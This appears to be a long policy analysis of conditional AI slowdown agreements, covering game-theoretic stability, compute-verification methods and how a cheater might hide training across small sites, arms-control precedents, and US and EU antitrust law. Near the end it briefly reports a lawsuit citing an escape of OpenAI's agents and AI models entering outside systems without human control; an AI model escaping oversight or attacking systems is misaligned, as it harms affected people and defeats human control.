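Gan's game is about countries, but the leading American companies are closer to its case of equal rivals than to its main example. If the reasoning carries over, a pact between those companies would need faster and cheaper monitoring than a treaty with China. This may be possible because outside evaluators with the same access as employees could report every week. Governments are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors do the same in their most sensitive laboratories.

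### Agreements that only verify

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a way to build the monitoring into AI chips. A second processor, sealed in with each chip, could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or stop it from doing prohibited work. The paper also discusses when two rival powers would keep an agreement based on such chips.

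Let the agreement be worth 1 to each side and winning a race be worth $U$. Let $d$ be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and $q$ the chance that the side which cheats first wins. Losing counts as 0, the same as catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

$$U(1-d)\,q < 1.$$

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10%, a side will cheat only if its chance of winning, $q$, is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to 56%, and the risk would have to be about 33% to bring it back to roughly 75%. Fast detection helps by keeping $q$ close to one half, since the other side can start racing almost at once.

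Aarne and Petrie also say that cheating is never worthwhile, even for a side that is certain to win, once the risk exceeds $1/U$, where $U$ is the value of the prize. But their inequality gives a threshold of $1-1/U$. This changes the threshold from 67% to 33% for a prize of 1.5, and from 25% to 75% for a prize of 4. The correct threshold therefore rises with the prize, as one would expect.

Their condition omits the cost of monitoring, so it covers only the first of Gan's two tests. It also doesn't include time, so a side that would keep the agreement on the first day would keep it forever unless $q$ changed. But the growing stock of compute that Gan describes is a reason to expect $q$ to rise.

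The two kinds of agreement that the sealed processors allow fail in different ways. Under an agreement that only verifies, the chips report prohibited work but don't prevent it. A cheater gains little, because its rival can respond with its own unrestricted chips. However, Aarne and Petrie warn that both sides would still hold huge numbers of chips that they could immediately turn to forbidden work (a "compute overhang"), so the collapse of the agreement could set off an extremely fast and dangerous race. Chips that block prohibited work would slow that race, but a country that found a way around the controls might build up a large lead while its rival's chips were still locked.

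On balance, they expect verification alone to be more stable unless a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they don't consider plausible at present. The overhang and Gan's shrinking window both arise because chips pile up during a pause. In Gan's model, the window wouldn't shrink if compute stopped growing. A mutual cap that also limited the production of new chips would therefore last longer and be less disruptive if it collapsed.

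### What monitors would look for

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements. The main methods are:

- **Counting chips.** Countries declare the AI chips they have, and monitors track each new one from the factory to a registered data centre. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, their memory or the machines that print them, so this is fairly practical.
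- **Inspecting data centres.** Inspectors visit or stay on site, with help from tamper-proof cameras and from sensors that record power use and network traffic.
- **Auditing training runs.** A developer declares what it trained. Inspectors rerun parts of the work to see whether they get the same result, and check that all the declared work adds up to what the chips could have done.
- **Controlling the hardware.** Chips might need a licence that expires, have limits on how fast they can exchange data, or contain an off-switch.

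Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Further work would probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot the large cooling plants of data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 chips as powerful as NVIDIA's H100. A site with 1,000 such chips has the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

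A secret advance might not need an enormous site. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that about 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of $10^{27}$ operations in two years. Two of the eight proposals would ban runs above that size. A single site housing all the chips would draw 32 megawatts and be visible from space, so a careful cheater would spread the work over many small sites.

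Electricity use could reveal small hidden sites. A site with 16 chips uses as much power as about 20 American households and, unlike most businesses, uses it day and night. In British Columbia, the power company looked for stolen electricity by comparing the flow into local lines with the readings on customers' meters. Parshall estimates that the company was looking for some 4,000 cannabis farms, each using about as much power as a 16-chip site, and it cut the theft by more than 80%. Chips hidden behind the meter of a large factory are harder to find. In many scenarios, finding them would take around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as America's workplace safety regulator carries out.

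Splitting up the work also creates more chances to get caught. Dividing 20,000 chips into groups of 16 takes 1,250 sites. If monitors had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they would have a 71% chance of finding at least one. That is more than twice the chance needed for deterrence in Gan's main example. But Parshall's figures are for the United States and leave out sites that generate their own power. American monitors would need data from Chinese power companies to use the same method in China.

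Counting chips also gives others more time to respond, because a secret programme with fewer chips is slower. By Gan's equations, the follower that catches up in 4.4 months with as much compute as the leader would need about eight months with a quarter as much, and about two years with 1%. These figures assume that the hidden stock grows as fast as everyone else's. If monitors tracked every new chip and the hidden stock stayed at 1% of the leader's original compute, catching up would take more than four years no matter when the follower started. Tracking new chips could therefore keep the time to respond from shrinking, even if some old chips stayed hidden.

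According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project thinks that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that equipping these for verification would at first cost less than $10 billion. Even so, 1% of 20 million chips is 200,000, ten times as many as Parshall's training run needs. The project also argues that a covert programme on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones, but this is less reassuring during a pause, when the open programmes aren't advancing.

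### What is ready now

The verification methods that rely on people are the most advanced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, any of which could in principle work alone if fully developed. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence need little new technology. Until researchers make substantial progress, a rival could probably circumvent security features in chips, devices that intercept network traffic and sensors that measure power use.

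*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical mechanisms and similarly concludes that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring are usable today. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

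Other researchers are more hopeful about the timetable. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think many agreements could likely be verified even if the need arises very soon, given enough political will and some help from the monitored countries. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think verifying rules for data centres could take a few years of serious effort. Two papers from 2026 show that much of this work remains. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) relies on measurements from an NVIDIA H200, not from a data centre with thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record all data entering or leaving a data centre, but offers only a schematic design.

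Gan's low threshold for deterrence makes imperfect detection methods more useful than they might seem. Suppose 200 people know about a secret programme and each has an independent 0.2% chance of revealing it within a year. The chance that at least one does is 33%, just above the 32% that Gan's main example requires. Two years into the pause, though, deterrence requires the same chance of discovery within less than six months. Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblowing depends on how many people a government needs to involve and how loyal they are.

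False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in the game, where monitors never make a mistake. If each month of a pause has a 1% chance of a false alarm serious enough to make one side restart, the chance of such an alarm within 19 months is about 17%. A country could investigate before it restarts, but in Gan's example each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months.

### When monitoring gives secrets away

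The political scientists Coe and Vaynman raise a more basic objection to monitoring in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They argue that inspections must reveal enough to make cheating likely to be detected, but not so much that the inspecting country gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements, and the countries keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the rest of the world that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended.

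An inspector who checks a training run may also learn how the developer trains its models, and one who knows where the chips are can tell a hostile government what to sabotage. Gan's monitoring cost covers money and other resources but not this loss of security. If governments weighed this loss as heavily as the monitoring cost, the total would double, and in the main example the agreement could never start. Leaks could also shorten the response window, because a follower that learned the leader's methods through inspections would need less time to catch up if it later cheated.

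Some verification methods expose less of a developer's work than others. Satellites need no access, but they find only large sites. Inspectors could run audits on a small computing cluster that both sides have secured, and so learn whether a declaration is true without taking away the model or the code. Aarne and Petrie's sealed processors would prove only what the owner agreed to prove, and the owner could refuse.

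Each side would still have to trust the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving every chip two processors, one built by each rival bloc, so that hidden flaws in one would not be enough to defeat the system. They also suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, testing one in every thousand devices would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of them. But a cheater trying to smuggle a finished model out of the system may need to compromise only one chip, which the same test would almost certainly miss.

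## What do earlier limits between rivals show about conditional restraint?

In the twentieth century, rival governments tried most of the forms of restraint that AI developers now discuss, applying them to nuclear tests, biological weapons, battleships and the gases that destroy the ozone layer.

### A moratorium without a treaty

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. The United States and Britain stopped on 31 October, but the Soviet Union carried on. On 7 November Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its offer, but that the country would hold back "for the time being" anyway (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). The Soviet Union had stopped testing a few days earlier, and none of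 the three countries tested again for almost three years, whereas a grim trigger would have ended the moratorium in its first week.

The promises soon became looser. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume nuclear testing and promised only to announce it first (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). American laboratories kept working on weapons throughout. The Soviet government had pledged in August 1959 not to test unless the Western powers did, according to Papers Past's *Atom Tests*. France, which had promised nothing, tested four times in the Sahara in 1960 and 1961.

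On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It then set off about 50 explosions so quickly that it must have been preparing for months while it negotiated, according to the University of Groningen's *Approaches toward world peace*. The preparations didn't break the Soviet pledge, which covered only explosions. A pause on large AI training runs that still allowed smaller research would similarly let developers prepare to resume.

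A week after the Soviet decision to test, American intelligence analysts judged in the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) that Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to test first and take the blame. When it didn't, they went ahead themselves, partly because of the crisis over Berlin. The analysts also thought that the Soviet military urgently wanted tests for missile defence. If the analysts were right, each month of restraint had become a greater disadvantage for the Soviet side, and the American decision to keep waiting didn't change that.

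Talks on a nuclear test ban stalled over underground tests. The experts had judged their proposed detection system largely on a single underground explosion, and further American tests in October 1958 showed that the system would detect less than they had thought, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. Inspectors could have filled the gap, but the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet government feared they would discover how much it had exaggerated its missile and bomber forces. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory, and went on testing underground.

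### A pause that the rival ignored

The closest precedent for Irving's limited unilateral pause is the Soviet nuclear test moratorium that Mikhail Gorbachev began on 6 August 1985. It was due to end that December, but he extended it four times. In March 1986 he said it would last until the next American test. When the United States tested in April, the Soviet government declared itself free to resume, but it extended the moratorium again after the Chernobyl accident. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a Soviet count of 24 American tests by mid-December.

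In a secret memo, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center, 1986), five Soviet officials, including the defence minister, told the party leadership that the moratorium had been very valuable politically but that continuing it might harm Soviet security. They proposed resuming tests only after the first American test of 1987, and stopping again whenever the United States did. To keep the political credit, they planned to test at about the old rate, without making up for the tests they had missed. The United States tested in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February, after a pause of nearly 19 months.

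Washington probably learned from Gorbachev's repeated extensions that it could ignore his deadlines. But the White House had said all along that it needed to test, so a firmer deadline would most likely have ended the pause sooner without persuading the Americans to join. The Soviet Union may also have given up little at first by pausing. Specialists at NATO believed that it had finished testing the warheads for its two newest missiles before the pause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. An AI company that pauses just after finishing its best model would invite the same suspicion.

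The moratorium brought good publicity and also let American scientists set up monitoring equipment at the main Soviet test site, which would have been unthinkable a few years earlier. They had to switch it off when testing resumed, according to *Soviets to resume N-testing* (Papers Past).

In October 1991, Gorbachev again stopped nuclear testing. This time the United States followed within a year, and it hasn't tested since September 1992. His offer had hardly changed, but the Cold War was over and new warheads were worth much less to both sides.

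### Giving up germ weapons first

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union to do anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks and kept only defensive research. A treaty banning the weapons opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, with the Soviet Union as one of its founding members.

In 1975 the Soviet government was secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history, although the record at the time would have suggested that unilateral restraint had been a great success. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

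The treaty has no inspections. Nixon could accept that because the United States had nuclear weapons and its military saw little use for germs, so American security hardly depended on Soviet compliance. Because the United States gave up so little, its restraint is a poor guide to what happens when a developer gives up something it badly wants. The American step also failed to convince some scientists from the Soviet programme, who later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

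### Battleship limits with a way out

The naval treaties between the world wars are the best precedent for competitor clauses, because they set out in detail what a party could do if another country built more. The first, signed in Washington in 1922, limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) allows 525,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches.

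| Treaty | What opens the way out | What the other parties may do |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | One party gives two years' notice, to end the treaty in December 1936 or later | Nothing more is needed, since the treaty ends for all |
| London, 1930 | A party decides that building by an outsider affects its security | Increase their own tonnage in proportion |
| London, 1936 | An outsider builds or authorises a ship above the limits | Exceed the limits too, after three months of consultation |

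The 1930 clause, which Papers Past reproduces, left each party to judge its own needs. A British minister confirmed to Parliament that no tribunal could overrule that judgment (Hansard, 1936). In July 1936, Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit. The United States kept the same amount, "very reluctantly", and Japan kept about 27,000 tons of submarines and destroyers, according to Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels* and *Naval Treaty*. The exception led three navies to delay scrapping some old ships, a modest result for a clause that seems easy to abuse.

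The Washington treaty, by contrast, ended because Japan would no longer accept a fixed ratio that left it with three-fifths of the tonnage allowed to either the United States or Britain, as Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and walked out of the next conference when the other powers refused it an equal limit. The cap's failure did not depend on anyone catching Japan cheating. A cap that freezes today's ranking in AI would likewise require whoever is behind to accept staying behind.

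Britain, France and the United States signed a naval treaty without Japan in 1936 (text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). It limited guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any signatory of the earlier Washington Naval Treaty hadn't agreed to 14 by April 1937. Most other naval powers were willing to agree, but Japan declined five days before the deadline, and the limit rose to 16 inches for everyone.

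Reports then spread that Japan was building ships far above 35,000 tons. In February 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938), the American secretary of state, admitted there was no "completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship but thought the refusal itself affected his country's security. France wasn't certain either, and warned its partners about the consequences of being the first to depart from the treaty. Britain and the United States invoked the clause anyway. In June the three parties raised the limit to 45,000 tons, which the British navy minister described in Hansard (1938) as more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the parties could agree on.

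The Spectator's *Japan and Bigger Battleships* (1938) warned that Japan's silence would lead other countries to build larger ships, and that Japan would then have to build them too, whether or not it had meant to. The fear was reasonable, but Japan had already begun work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. Britain and the United States had therefore guessed correctly that Japan was building larger ships, but they couldn't have told from their evidence if they were wrong. AI companies that can't see one another's training runs would have to make the same sort of guess.

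The escape clause kept the treaty in force until war broke out in 1939 by allowing higher limits instead of ending them altogether. But a single country outside the treaty had led all its members to raise their limits, first on guns and then on ship size.

### How the Montreal Protocol drew in holdouts

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It could take effect only once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. This condition works like an assurance contract, except that a third of the market could stay outside and sell to everyone else.

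The negotiators dealt with that through trade. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year, and later stopped exporting to them and importing many products that contained them. The larger the membership, the more an outsider lost. Suppose that staying out saves a country 2 in the cost of switching to other chemicals, but loses it trade worth $5m$, where $m$ is the share of the world market inside the treaty. The country does better to join if

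$$5m > 2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m > 40\%.$$

With these made-up numbers, each country prefers joining to staying out only when participation is above 40%, so a treaty that takes effect at two-thirds participation starts well above that tipping point. The trade rules turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and the threshold for entry into force gets the players to the better equilibrium.

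Penalties weren't the only reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 richer ones paid into a fund to help them switch. China joined in 1991, India in 1992, and eventually every country in the United Nations. The chemical industry was also developing substitutes to sell, and American officials had estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to the United States even if no other country cut them. Cheating can be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

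### Why so few caps hold

Inspections can reveal too much or too little, so Coe and Vaynman's theory allows for only two kinds of workable agreement. In the first, each side can check the other from outside. In the second, inspectors are necessary but wouldn't learn much that could be used against their hosts.

Battleships suited limits that didn't need inspectors, because they took years to build, usually in the open, and nobody could mistake one for a civilian ship. Limits on aircraft failed because a factory for airliners could soon turn out bombers, and it would have taken inspectors to tell which it was making. Britain had accepted inspections of Germany but not of itself, partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. Coe and Vaynman seem a little too confident about ships, since foreign governments knew that Japan was building something when it built the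 battleship *Yamato* but couldn't prove the ship's size.

Better technology can make the first kind of agreement possible. A proposed freeze on nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, once satellites could count missile silos. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is an example of the second kind. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled for more limited inspections, including a sensor outside one factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

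Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a country was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however valuable a head start was. Perfect inspectors would spot cheating at once, so a country that cheated would gain no more than it could have gained without an agreement. The collapse of 1961 shows how hard this would be, because inspectors would have to notice the preparations as well as the first explosion. Gan is less optimistic because, in his model, monitoring can cost more than the agreement is worth.

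| Limit | Parties | Could others see cheating? | Value of a head start | Penalty for outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | 3 | Most explosions, but not preparations | High | None | Collapsed after 34 months |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | 1 | Largely | Moderate | None | Ended after nearly 19 months |
| Biological weapons treaty, 1972 | Most countries | No | Low for the United States, high for Soviet planners | None | Still in force, but one party cheated for nearly 20 years |
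| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | 5 | Yes, for large ships | Low, since ships took years | None | Held until Japan left |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Every country | Yes, in the air | Low | Loss of trade | Still holds |

The number of parties explains very little, since the smallest groups failed and the largest succeeded. Being able to see what rivals are doing seems to help a great deal but isn't enough. Anyone could see that the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1985, yet both test moratoriums failed when one side decided it needed more tests. The value of a head start fits the results best, though historians can judge that more easily than governments could at the time. Only the Montreal Protocol penalized outsiders, but cheap substitutes were also available, so its success can't show how much the penalties would achieve alone. Five cases are far too few to separate these causes.

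### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI looks more like aircraft in the 1920s than like battleships, because the same chips can serve customers or train a more dangerous model, and the two uses look much alike from outside the data centre. Limits on the number of chips or the size of data centres would be closer to the limits on battleship tonnage, while limits on what a model can do would be closer to the limits on air forces, which countries never managed to agree on.

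An AI developer that falls behind can copy a rival's model by stealing a file or by studying the model's replies to questions, which no one could do with a battleship. A head start may therefore be worth less than it was in 1961, but a cap is also harder to enforce against people who never signed it.

Most of the weapons in these cases were dangerous mainly to the other side, whereas an AI system that escapes control could harm its own developer first. AI resembles CFCs in this way, since they damaged the ozone layer above the countries that made them. This risk gives developers a reason for restraint that rival navies lacked, but only if they believe in it. Governments accepted the Montreal limits with good evidence that CFCs could destroy ozone, while AI developers still disagree about whether their systems could cause a catastrophe. AI developers also have no harmless substitute to sell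 instead.

The old agreements could work slowly because warships took years to build. The *Yamato* took about four years from the start of construction to entering service, so the three months of consultation in the 1936 treaty were about a sixteenth of that time. The same consultation would take up a quarter of the 12-month catch-up time in Gan's main example.

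## Can competing companies lawfully agree on a cap among themselves?

Competition law restricts agreements between companies, but it doesn't stop governments from limiting their own weapons, as they did in the naval treaties and test bans. In the United States, AI developers may each decide to hold back, and they may share a good deal of safety information. A contract between them to delay training or release could be illegal, though no court has yet ruled on one.

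### Why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

Two companies that fix prices are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather charge $30 each than $20 each, but either can gain by undercutting the other. Competition law is designed to keep them in that dilemma, because their customers benefit when the agreement fails. An agreement to slow AI development can have the same structure, but if racing makes a catastrophe more likely, the public may lose more from competition than it gains.

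Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, a Lawfare article, that courts apply it in two ways. They treat nakedly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

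A court could judge a joint pause under either standard. Felstead thinks a pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as a restriction of output, a classic cartel offence. Judges usually reserve automatic condemnation for agreements whose only plausible purpose is to suppress competition, so developers with real evidence of danger would have a fair chance of being judged under the rule of reason.

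AI developers who agreed on a cap might still lose an antitrust case, because safety may not count as a benefit for competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public and left such arguments to Congress. AI developers could try to present safety as part of the quality of their product. That argument might work when the risk is that an agent deletes its customers' files, but less well when the risk is that an agent escapes and harms people who aren't customers.

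European Union law addresses the problem more directly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development", as a capability cap does. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhaust than the law required. AI developers would be holding back a danger rather than an improvement, but the case shows that rivals can break the law by agreeing only on technology.

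An agreement can escape the European ban if it brings enough benefits, gives customers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate it. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies. In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) wrote that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but that is much weaker than a waiver.

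### From sharing information to delaying a model

Sharing safety information carries the least legal risk. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can already do this through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, but only public ones. Felstead suspects they feared that sharing unreleased models would bring closer scrutiny. The legal risk grows if companies exchange release dates or training plans, because each could then match the others' pace without an explicit agreement.

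Adopting a common test carries somewhat more legal risk. If developers agree only on how to measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon, each can still decide for itself what to do with the result. If they also agree not to release models that fail, their agreement limits output. A test could also shut out smaller companies, for instance by requiring laboratory trials that only the largest developers can afford.

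An agreement between competitors to delay training or release is the riskiest kind, because it directly limits what they produce. A short delay with a good reason would be easier to defend than a long one, but it would still limit output.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it doesn't stop a developer from pausing alone. Conditional commitments are harder to classify. Felstead's example is OpenAI's promise, in its charter, to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but the rival would presumably have to accept its assistance, and a court might then find an agreement to restrict output.

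Companies can also face legal action over public statements. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. The FTC alleged that Valassis's chief executive had invited the company's only rival to end a price war during a call with investors. An AI executive who promises to stop training if named rivals also stop is making a similar offer, though for a very different reason. Anthropic's competitor clauses carry less legal risk because the company can match a rival's safeguards without the rival agreeing to anything.

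### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed scheme that companies could run themselves is the one in *Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. When developer A's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, A pauses and so do its rivals, B and C. The four versions differ in what makes B and C stop:

| Version | Why B and C stop | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
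| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, if each really decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | They have agreed to pause under set conditions | High |
| Shared auditor | They have agreed to pause if any model fails the same auditor's tests | High |
| Legal requirement | The law requires it | Low |

Competition law is mainly a problem for the two middle versions. A shared auditor would help by letting A show its model to the auditor rather than to B and C, but the developers would still have promised one another to stop. Even the voluntary version carries some risk, because A has to notify its competitors, and a plaintiff could argue that A's notice was an offer and that the competitors accepted it by pausing.

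The middle versions are also the ones that solve the problem of going first and don't have to wait for a legislature. Competition law is therefore the greatest obstacle to caps that companies could set up quickly and rely on.

The scheme also faces a fair objection on competition grounds. B might have spent heavily on safety and built a model that passed every test, yet have to stop because A's model failed, which would reduce B's reward for being careful. The scheme is easier to defend if B has to stop only when its own work is likely to produce the same dangerous ability.

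### The waiver request and the lawsuit

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work on safety.

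The two positions are more compatible than they sound. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators. Each company can do that alone. Amodei also wanted the companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and such an agreement is legally risky.

On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages for a nationwide class of subscribers. Huamani reports that they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. On their account, a cap is illegal only if the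 companies agree on it privately.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, which is unusual for a cartel case. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses and don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. If courts accept that reasoning, a company that publicly asks whether a safety agreement is legal makes itself easier to sue.

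The endorsements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement because they were so vague. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports a more serious allegation by the plaintiffs, that company representatives had met privately and regularly in a working group since July. OpenAI's policy chief confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The companies have a good defence if they discussed test methods and incidents, but a much weaker one if they discussed when to train or release models.

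The plaintiffs also have to show harm. They argue that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would under competition, but they concede that no effect on products has appeared yet. Damages could still be large. Suppose a court found that an agreement had made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less to 10 million people for a year. Each would have lost $12, for a total of $120 million, and tripled damages would be $360 million. A company might avoid a useful agreement because of that risk, even if it thought it would probably win.

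Levine reports that by early October no defendant had responded to the complaint and no judge had certified a class. The responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

The companies also face pressure to make their models safer. In November the campaign group Public Citizen and three other organisations brought a case in a California state court, with Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The complaint cites the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and other incidents in which AI models attacked or entered outside systems without human control. The case is compatible with *Buist*, since a company could respond to both by making its own models safer without consulting its rivals.

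### Exemption or guidance?

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed government guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another would rather have the government regulate AI in advance than rely on developers' incentives. Only one was clearly open to an exemption, and that expert thought explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would be a slippery slope.

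One expert questioned whether the ordinary rules can handle the problem. The expert thought that the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety, and that allowing this would invite companies to cite every other social goal as a defense. The expert still preferred agency guidance to legislation because guidance is easier to amend.

Guidance would probably be enough to let companies share information and use common tests. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Guidance would do less for a joint pause. The Department of Justice can issue a "business review" letter on a specific plan, but the letter only describes how the department intends to enforce the law, so subscribers could still sue.

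Felstead therefore proposes changes to the law as well as new guidance. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, which in the example above would be $120 million instead of $360 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead wants Congress to extend it to restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. Congress could also create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the one it passed for cyber threats in 2015.

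The 90-day assurance contract described earlier would partly fit this proposal. It has an end date and outside evaluators, but it takes effect once A, B and C have signed, whether or not anyone has found a new danger. Felstead suggests protecting agreements only when a specific event triggers them, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability. If the contract had such a trigger, it would closely resemble coordinated pausing.

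Congress may be unwilling to go even that far. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to exempt AI companies that share information about threats, but the bill wouldn't protect a joint pause. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. A change of guidance looks slightly more likely. The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC.

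### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Ferguson may like guidelines, but he is wary of antitrust exemptions. He said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek them while lobbying for regulation, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The Trump administration later called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

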